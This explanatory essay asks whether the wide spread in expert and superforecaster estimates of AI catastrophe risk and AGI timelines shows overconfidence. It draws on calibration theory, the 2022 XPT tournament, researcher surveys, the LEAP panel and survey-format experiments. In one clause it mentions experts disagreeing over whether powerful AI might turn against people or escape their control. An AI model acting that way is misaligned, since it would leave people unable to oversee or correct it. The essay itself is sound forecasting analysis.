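# Expert disagreement as evidence of overconfidence about AI risk

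## What would it mean for a forecaster to be overconfident about AI risk?

AI researchers, experienced forecasters and employees of AI companies regularly estimate how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and when very capable systems will arrive. Their estimates differ enormously. In a 2023 project of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, the median probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% in a group of sceptics and 20% in a group of worried experts, about 170 times as high. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) defines such a catastrophe, for both groups, as either human extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

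A gap of that size suggests that somebody is badly wrong. Some people draw the stronger conclusion that many of those who hold such views are overconfident. Whether the gap supports that conclusion depends on what overconfidence means, which is different for a probability than for a date.

### Calibration, accuracy and the Brier score

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% that a person assigns to a clearly described event. Forecasters are calibrated if their probabilities match how often such events happen, so that about a fifth of the things they call 20% likely happen. They are overconfident if their probabilities are too close to 0% or 100% given how often they are wrong, for example if only 80% of the things they call 95% likely happen.

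Accuracy, a separate property, is how close the forecasts come to what happened. It is usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose it rains on 20 days out of 100. Ana knows only the long-run rainfall records and forecasts 20% every morning. Bo looks at the radar and forecasts 80% on 20 mornings, and it rains on 16 of those days. On the other 80 mornings he forecasts 5%, and it rains on 4. Carla looks at the same radar but forecasts 100% on the mornings when Bo forecasts 80%, and 0% on the rest.

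| | On Bo's 20 wet-looking days | On the other 80 days | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 20% | yes | 0.16 |
| Bo | 80% | 5% | yes | 0.07 |
| Carla | 100% | 0% | no, overconfident | 0.08 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated and almost useless. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives an even cheaper way to look good: forecast 50% for heads on a fair coin, over and over. What separates Ana from Bo is information, and *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) draws the same contrast between a forecaster who uses only historical averages and an ideal weather model. Statisticians say that Bo's forecasts are sharper, meaning more concentrated, and the standard advice, which *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) repeats, is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. Carla goes past that point. Of her 0.08,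 Bo's 0.07 is the part that nobody with that radar could avoid, and the remaining 0.01 is the price of her overconfidence. (*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) treats this way of splitting a score in general.)

Two features of the example matter for AI. Carla is overconfident but still outperforms Ana by a clear margin, so showing that a forecaster is overconfident doesn't show that a less confident one would do better. Ana and Bo disagree every morning, although both are calibrated.

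### Why one question cannot show calibration

Calibration belongs to a stack of forecasts. Nobody can read it off a single one, and the 2100 question is a single one.

If no catastrophe happens by 2100, the sceptic who forecast 0.12% will have given a probability of 99.88% to what happened, and the worried expert who forecast 20% will have given it 80%. That favours the sceptic by a ratio of 1.25 to 1, which is very weak evidence. A catastrophe would favour the worried expert by about 170 to 1, though there might be no survivors to compare the forecasts.

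Enough comparable questions would help show whether a forecaster is overconfident. If 20% were the right probability for each of fourteen independent events, there would be only about a 4% chance that none of them happened, so fourteen non-events in a row would suggest that 20% was too high. Small probabilities take many more questions to test. Ruling out 1% in favor of 0.12% with similar confidence would take about 300 such questions without a single catastrophe. Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that if people forecast a batch of one-in-a-billion events, probably none will happen, and nobody will learn whether the person who said 1% or the person who said one in a million was closer.

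Forecasters of human extinction can't learn from their mistakes because they get no feedback on their predictions. Weather forecasters appear to be particularly well calibrated, and *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* links overconfidence to how often, and in what form, people get feedback. Any evidence that extinction forecasters are overconfident has to be indirect. It can come from their record on other questions or from comparing them with one another.

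### A date has a width, a one-off event does not

The institute also asked its two groups when AI will displace humans as the primary force determining the future. The worried experts' median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. A single year gives only the middle of a forecaster's view, which is a probability distribution over all the years in which the thing might happen. Forecasters often summarise this distribution with an 80% interval, a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the true date.

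When forecasters give a date as an interval, they are overconfident if the interval is too narrow. If a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve and their "80%" intervals are half as wide as they should be, those intervals will contain the true date a little under half the time. If one person's interval runs from 2030 to 2040 and another's from 2060 to 2100, we already know that at least one of them will miss. One miss proves little about either person, since a calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals miss a fifth of the time.

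The catastrophe question has two possible outcomes, and each forecaster gives a single probability of catastrophe. Forecasts of 0.12% and 20% both allow for either outcome, so neither outcome would strictly refute either forecaster. A single probability can be too extreme, but it can't be too narrow because it has no width.

People do nevertheless put ranges around probabilities ("5%, but anywhere from 1% to 20%"), and they mean different things by them.

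People who give a range for a probability often mean that their estimate might change. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a person at 25% who is waiting for the answer to a nearer-term question. There is a 20% chance that the answer will lower this person's estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance that it will raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by those chances, the two figures average 25%, as they must if the person reasons consistently. The person can therefore expect their estimate to change and still put the probability at 25% today.

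Other ranges describe a group. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the error bars around the median risk estimates show how much those medians might have differed with another sample of people. These bars could be very short even if every member of the group was very unsure of their own estimate.

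A range can also represent missing evidence. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, advises policymakers to assess the strength of the evidence for an outcome separately from the strength of the evidence against it. The evidence for the outcome sets a lower bound, called Belief. Subtracting the weight of the evidence against it from 100% gives an upper bound, called Plausibility. If an analyst, based on the evidence, assigns 5% to a catastrophe and 60% against it, the range runs from 5% to 40%, and the 35-point gap represents ignorance.

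Adding a range doesn't justify an extreme estimate. If someone says "about 0.1%, though it might really be 10%" and gives even a one-in-ten chance that the 10% figure is right, they should report a probability of about 1.1%. Many participants in both of the institute's groups told Rosenberg and colleagues that they weren't claiming to predict distant events with confidence. A sceptic can say this sincerely and still answer 0.12%, if they respond to their ignorance by relying on humanity's long record of survival. But in giving that answer, they also assign a 99.88% probability to the catastrophe not happening by 2100.

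### The argument from disagreement

The case for widespread overconfidence can now be set out in steps.

1. The forecasters are answering the same question.
2. They have much the same evidence.
3. Their confident answers are incompatible, in that the shared evidence cannot support them all.
4. So many of the forecasters are miscalibrated, and specifically too confident.
5. So a person who cannot show that they are an exception should be less sure.

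Every one of these steps is open to dispute.

Forecasters who appear to disagree may be answering different questions. "Catastrophe" may mean extinction in one survey and the death of a tenth of humanity in another. Even when given a careful definition, two people may picture different events.

Forecasters who have read the same published arguments may still have different evidence. An employee of an AI company may have worked with unreleased systems, and a veteran forecaster may have a feel for how often alarming predictions turn out to be wrong. Neither can convey that in a document. If they are in the same position as Ana and Bo, they can disagree and both be perfectly calibrated.

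*Incompatible answers.* If two forecasters give date ranges that don't overlap, they can't both be right. Two different probabilities for a one-off event are incompatible only if a given body of evidence supports just one probability, which some philosophers deny. On their view, two people who start from different assumptions about how fast the world changes could reasonably arrive at 0.12% and 20% from the same evidence.

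If the shared evidence does support one answer, the gap between forecasts shows that someone is wrong, but not who, or whether many forecasters are too confident. One group could be about right, or both could be wrong in the same direction. Karger cautioned Rodriguez against assuming that the truth lies somewhere between the experts and the superforecasters. A large error also isn't always overconfidence in the ordinary sense. If the right figure is 5%, the sceptic at 0.12% is overconfident because that forecast is too near zero, while the expert at 20% has erred towards the middle of the scale. That expert may well be overconfident about an assumption behind the forecast, such as an early date for powerful AI, or about a chain of theoretical reasoning, but the 20% alone doesn't show it.

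Advice to be less sure is clear when the forecast is a date, because the forecaster can widen the interval. It is ambiguous when the forecast is the probability of an event. Presumably the forecaster should move towards other people's estimates, which for the expert at 20% could mean going down. Nobody thinks that disagreement should move a sceptic towards 50% merely because that is the least committal number.

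The last step also has an exemption written into it, and one group has an obvious claim to use it.

### Who the superforecasters are

Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people researchers had selected for their record of accurate forecasts. The label comes from a competition that a research agency of the US intelligence community held from 2011 to 2015. The agency funded five university groups to predict hundreds of outcomes of the kind intelligence analysts face, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*). The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year with forecasts from volunteers. Each year it named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams together.

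The superforecasters' success was mostly skill. If it had been luck, nearly all of them would have dropped out of the top 2% the following year, but about 70% stayed in, according to Kokotajlo (2019) in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* also reports that they stayed accurate two years running, instead of slipping back towards the average as one would have expected. The best of them in the second year scored 0.14, against 0.53 for random guessing, on an older version of the Brier score that doubles the figures for yes-or-no questions. Kokotajlo estimates that this is roughly what a person would get by being 93% sure each time and right 93% of the time.

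But the organisers generally asked about events more than a month and less than a year away, and chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Muehlhauser notes that most of the project's forecasts were for only one to six months ahead, and concludes that they provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts ten years out. A forecast of 0.12% for the year 2100 is far outside that record, because the date is much more distant and the probability much lower.

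The Brier score barely penalizes errors among small probabilities. A forecaster who says 70% when 60% is right gets an average penalty 0.01 higher than the correct forecast would. For one who says 0.1% when 1% is right, the difference is only about 0.00008, even though the forecast is off by a factor of ten. A person could therefore win tournaments for years without being good at telling 1% from 0.1%.

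Records of long-range forecasts are scarce, and they come from people other than those now forecasting AI risk. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. It covered national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, which were chosen because they change slowly and so gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. It warns that the samples were small and the forecasters rushed. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The nuclear result gives some support for trusting AI experts' long-range forecasts over those of generalists who disagree with them.

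## How far apart are the estimates?

The 170-fold gap between the medians of the sceptics and the worried experts comes from only 22 people, whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together because they disagreed. It shows how far apart two camps can be. The best evidence on how much estimates of extinction risk differ among people who weren't chosen for their disagreement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a larger project the institute ran the year before.

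### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Some summaries swap these figures, which can't be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI extinction.) Only some of the experts worked on AI. Others studied engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and a small group studied existential risk in general.

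Participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the organisers combined these into mixed teams. In the last, each team could read another team's summary of its reasoning and revise its own forecasts.

Forecasters can easily be rewarded for accuracy on questions that will be answered within two years, but not on the risk of extinction by 2100. For distant questions, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it offered bonuses to people who did this well and also wrote persuasive arguments. The institute is testing whether those two skills are early signs of a reliable long-range forecaster. Few participants changed their minds, despite the bonuses for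 persuasive arguments.

For all causes together, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

The median superforecaster thought AI had a 0.0001% chance of causing human extinction by 2030, a 0.03% chance by 2050 and a 0.38% chance by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%.

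The experts' median is therefore 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The ratio shrinks for later dates, but the difference in percentage points grows, from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. The difference in percentage points matters more for deciding how much to spend on prevention, while the ratio is more useful for finding out whether two people picture the world differently. The figures for 2050 suggest that these groups did, since the experts' median for 2050 is more than a third of their median for 2100, while the superforecasters' is only about 8% of theirs. Part of the disagreement seems to have been about when dangerous AI could exist. Superforecasters at the time gave only about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that there was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do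 most mental work as well as people can.

Knowledge of AI explains less of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters than one might expect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3% for AI extinction by 2100, while the nuclear and biological experts gave 2% and the specialists in general existential risk gave 4.75%. Most of the gap therefore remains when the superforecasters are compared with people who specialise in other dangers.

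The AI experts' median is also less certain than it looks, because only 29 of them answered. Another sample of similar experts could plausibly have given a median anywhere from 0.49% to 10%. For the superforecasters, the plausible range is 0.10% to 0.75%, which overlaps slightly with the experts' range.

The experts were also not a random sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has worried about extinction for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement says that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. If so, the typical specialist may be less worried than the tournament's medians suggest. The tournament data can't show whether this is true, because they include no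 forecasts from the specialists who declined to take part.

### Disagreement within each group

Comparing medians hides most of the disagreement. In the individual answers the institute published, superforecasters' highest estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate. A probability can't exceed 100%, so that lowest estimate was at most one in 100 billion.

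That answer was extreme, but very small numbers were common. At least a tenth of the superforecasters put the chance below about one in five million. Half of the group gave less than 0.38%, and the answers within that half differed by orders of magnitude.

The AI experts gave higher answers that were closer together. Apart from two outliers, their answers ranged fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Two answers picked at random from such a range would typically differ by a factor of about ten, more than the eightfold gap between the AI experts' median and the superforecasters'. You can therefore infer rather little about someone's estimate from their group. The 15 general existential-risk experts agreed most, but their answers still varied by a factor of ten to a hundred.

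Individual estimates varied more for nearer dates. The AI experts' estimates for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude, and the middle half of the superforecasters' estimates also tended to be more spread out for 2030 than for 2100. Without feedback, people don't learn to tell a one-in-100,000 chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, and some participants may have typed a row of zeros to mean "no". Estimates this small also depend heavily on the question's wording.

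The smallest estimates are very hard to defend if they are meant literally. Suppose a superforecaster says one in 100 billion but grants a one-in-a-million chance that the experts who say 20% are right. That adds one in five million to the estimate, making it about 20,000 times as high. Anyone who stands by one in 100 billion must therefore be almost certain that the other side's whole way of thinking is wrong, which is far more certainty than an estimate of 0.1% requires.

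Nuclear war is a useful comparison because people have decades of experience with the danger to argue from. Superforecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 clustered around one in a thousand, although one person said one in a trillion. These estimates were somewhat less scattered than the same people's estimates for AI.

Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so their AI estimates seem to reflect more than their views on AI. Some people may be more worried by nature, but someone who believes governments handle emergencies badly would also have good reason to give higher estimates for all three.

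In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These believers also overestimated how high other people's long-run AI forecasts would be. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. Karger and colleagues think the pattern fits people who look for confirming evidence when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. This counts modestly against the worried forecasters, since people can misjudge what others think without misjudging AI.

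### Surveys since the tournament

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed a far larger group of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked respondents to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

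The median researcher gave the extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, and the mean estimate was 9%. About 42% of the researchers gave it less than 5%, and 38% gave it 10% or more. On three questions more directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the medians were 5% or 10%.

Many of these researchers were themselves unsure how things would turn out. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. These answers don't look overconfident in the way that an estimate of one in 100 billion does.

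The researchers' 5% isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38%, because the 5% is conditional on the machines being built and has no deadline. Someone who gives 5% on that condition, and thinks there is a 60% chance that such machines will exist early enough to do their damage by 2100, would give about 3% for the century. That happens to be the median estimate of the tournament's AI experts.

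Other surveys of AI researchers gave mixed results. Grace and colleagues list one from 2019 in which 524 researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors said they were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI will end up. These answers are compatible, because someone can be optimistic about AI and still take a 5% chance of disaster seriously.

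The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer.

In May and June 2026 the institute asked panellists how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Introducing LEAP* gives examples for the rapid scenario, such as AI that writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops new cures for cancer.

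In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow world, and 1%, 5% and 10% in the rapid world. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% in the rapid world, so AI was by far the largest concern there.

The experts disagree about which of these worlds is coming. When the panel began, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to judge in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and 28% to judge that it had been slow. But for someone who accepts both medians for 2100, this disagreement can only move the overall answer within the range of 2% to 10%. A fivefold difference matters a lot for policy, but it is very small compared with the range of individual answers in the XPT. Most of that range must come from other disagreements,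 such as what happens after 2030, whether powerful AI would turn against people or escape their control, and whether people could stop it in time.

The panellists' written explanations support this. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and force governments to act.

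Superforecasters give some bad AI outcomes a high probability. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters were, if anything, slightly more worried than experts about a disaster of this size, although those surveyed in 2022 were less worried than experts about human extinction.

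### People inside the AI companies

Employees of the leading AI companies have seen systems that outsiders haven't, but there is much less evidence about what they think of the risk. Most of it is remarks by well-known people. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, has refused to give an exact number but said that extinction by AI is less likely than extinction by an asteroid, which would put it below about one in a million this century.

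Taken at face value, these two insiders' estimates differ by a factor of at least 250,000, but the two weren't answering the same question. Amodei didn't specify an outcome or a date, and things could go really badly for humanity without everyone dying.

Surveys help only a little. In 2021, 44 people working on long-term AI risk gave a median 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. That could happen without anyone dying, and people who choose to work on AI risk tend to be worried about it already. The LEAP panel includes people from industry, but the institute's summaries combine their answers with those of all the other experts.

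Company leaders have an interest in making their technology sound both powerful and safe, so it is hard to know which way their estimates are biased. These remarks are good evidence that people who have built advanced AI seriously disagree, but they don't show how much the typical employee disagrees with the typical superforecaster.

### When very capable AI will arrive

Company insiders have been more willing to give dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic went further and predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher defined what would count as the prediction coming true and put the chance at about 6%. Redwood is an AI safety organisation, so both sides of this disagreement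 take powerful AI seriously.

The LEAP panel expects a longer wait. In April and May 2026 the institute asked when more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

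The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 2039 and 2065 dates describe a typical expert's uncertainty, not the range of opinion among experts. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

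The condition "if it does" is easy to overlook. If there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and half of that probability falls by 2050, the chance by 2050 is 40%. The chance by 2039 is only 20%.

The panel's experts and superforecasters also gave similar forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040, whereas the two groups' extinction forecasts in the XPT differed markedly. On a scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI will rank as a technology of the century, like electricity; 24% that it will rank as a technology of the millennium, like agriculture; and 11% that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. The superforecasters' figures were 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

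The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, now expects very capable AI far sooner than the LEAP panel does. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. By then, roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

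Their largest single reason is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thinks Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, and guesses that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulated futures that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

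Those results are close together partly because some of the methods start from the same METR estimate. If that estimate is wrong, several of the forecasts will be wrong too. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

The AI Futures forecasters also had about six more months of evidence than the LEAP panel, in a year of very fast progress, which may explain some of the gap. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judges that company leaders were only a little too optimistic about the previous 18 months, while superforecasters and experts expected too little progress.

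Older forecasts were at least as scattered. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues produced a combined forecast of a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and 50% by 2047. They fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves, so the result mixes each person's uncertainty with the differences between people. When they asked other researchers about the automation of all occupations, the 50% date was 2116, even though the two milestones sound nearly the same.

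Formal models haven't narrowed the range, and the choice of model can evidently matter as much as the choice of expert. Grace and colleagues cite a review in which the models' median dates for human-level or transformative AI ran from 2052 to beyond 3000. The earliest date came from a model that compares AI training with the computation done in living things, and the latest from one that counts the insights AI still needs.

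The table below lists the main estimates. Some are of risk and others are of dates, and even estimates of the same kind cover different outcomes.

| Group | Date of forecast | Outcome | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Highest answer 100 billion times the lowest, leaving out zeros |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | Nearly all from about 0.1% to near certainty |
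| XPT general existential-risk experts | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 4.75% | A factor of 10 to 100 |
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 42% of people below 5%; 38% at 10% or more |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Summary gives medians only |
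| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 10% chance by 2027, from the averaged curve |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 | Typical expert's own middle half: 2039 to 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 | Summary gives the median only |
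| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 | All the forecasters think 2027 likely |

People who expect powerful AI soon often sound more confident than people who expect it late, because their intervals cover fewer years. Before revising towards slightly later dates, a commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, an earlier forecast from the AI Futures Project, gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated by about mid-2028 and a 50% chance by early 2031, only two and a half years later. The median LEAP expert's 25% and 50% dates for AGI are roughly 2042 and 2057, about fifteen years apart, once the 20% chance of no AGI before 2100 is included.

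Relative to how far ahead they were looking, though, the two forecasters were about equally unsure. The commenter gave a 25% chance within roughly two and a half years and a 50% chance within roughly five. The LEAP expert gave the same chances within 16 and 31 years, so the time about doubled in both forecasts. Predicting an early date doesn't make a forecast overconfident, and an interval's width in years is a poor measure of confidence when one forecaster is looking five years ahead and another is looking thirty.

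## How much of the spread comes from the way the questions were asked?

All these comparisons assume that people were answering the same question and had a reason for giving one number instead of another. The Forecasting Research Institute found grounds to doubt the second assumption when it asked the public the XPT's extinction questions.

### Two ways of asking the public

The institute recruited 912 college graduates and asked them for percentages. Their median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'.

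It then asked the same group again in a different form. Respondents first saw ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. (Some summaries give the second figure for extinction from any cause.) The AI estimate had fallen by a factor of 600,000.

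The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The examples seem to have mattered. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute later removed the rarest example, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. He wasn't sure whether they were badly miscalibrated or just wanted to say the risk was very low.

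The 1-in-X format may have contributed too. People judge "1 in 50" to be a bigger chance than "20 in 1,000", though they are equal. Savadori and Pighin (2025) ran ten experiments for *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* and concluded that the main reason is how easily examples come to mind. If 1-in-X chances feel large, someone who wants to convey that extinction is very unlikely needs a bigger X. But this research is about how people read probabilities, not how they produce them, and the effect probably doesn't explain much of a 600,000-fold drop.

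Nobody knows which version of the survey gave better answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may work better than percentages for chances below 1%. It also advises against comparing 1-in-X figures with different denominators, because readers can mistake the bigger denominator for the bigger risk.

Examples can help when people know something about how the events compare. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to guess the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first said less than one in a million. After he gave her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. She could reason that stings probably kill more people than lightning does. It is much harder to compare AI-caused extinction with lightning, so in that case an example may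 do little more than suggest a number.

Asking for a percentage can also influence the answer, since the percentages people meet in daily life are mostly between 5% and 95%. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%. An earlier survey of Americans by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) also found a median of around 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. The typical public estimate has therefore ranged from 1 in 30 million to 15%, depending on the survey.

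### Would experts' answers move as much?

When Karger described the experiment in 2024, the institute had not yet tried it on superforecasters or experts. The effect might be smaller for them, because most of the experts had thought about these risks before the tournament and superforecasters use probabilities all the time. Many superforecasters also gave tiny probabilities without any examples to prompt them. But even a thousandfold drop, far smaller than the public's, would lower the AI experts' median from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

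The experiment casts more doubt on the level of the estimates than on the gap between the groups. Superforecasters and AI experts answered in the same format, so if it raised everyone's answers by the same factor, the experts' median for 2100 would still be eight times the superforecasters'. The format could explain the gap only if it affected one group more than the other, which is possible, since superforecasters may be more comfortable writing very small numbers.

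The XPT had no good way to reward accuracy about extinction by 2100. In a separate study of short-term questions, Karger and his colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One group simply gave forecasts, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The unpaid group did worse than both paid groups. If experts respond to incentives the same way, they probably made their extinction estimates in the XPT less carefully than their short-term forecasts.

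Karger read the tournament's discussions as they happened. He said some were excellent and others "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He now thinks the institute asked too many questions.

### Very small numbers and zeros

Karger believes that most people don't really know how to think about chances like one in 10,000 or one in a million, because they rarely encounter such unlikely events in daily life. Something with a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each day will happen about three times in an 80-year life. Most people will never see something with a one-in-a-million daily chance, so they get little practice in thinking about either probability.

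Some XPT participants answered exactly 0%, either because they thought the outcome impossible or, perhaps, because they rounded down. The difference matters because some ways of averaging depend heavily on the smallest answers. Suppose five people say 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.5% and the ordinary average is about 1.3%, whatever tiny number the first person had in mind. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five answers together and takes the fifth root, is 0.3% if that person meant 1 in 10,000, but 0.002% if they meant 1 in a quadrillion.

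Rounding can also push answers up. Someone who believes the chance is 0.2% but thinks in whole percentages has to choose between 0% and 1%, and will choose 1% if they don't want to call extinction impossible. That may be one reason 1% was the most common answer in the Rethink Priorities survey.

Replacing every answer below 1 in 10,000 with 1 in 10,000 gives a rough idea of how much the tiniest numbers matter. The superforecasters' highest estimate for 2100 can then be at most 10,000 times their lowest, down from 100 billion times. For 2030, the gap between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' medians shrinks from a factor of 200 to a factor of 2. The eightfold gap between their medians for 2100 doesn't change, because both are well above 1 in 10,000.

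A few months before the XPT began, the institute's researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments were poorly suited to existential risk. In 2023 the institute listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities as one of five research topics in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

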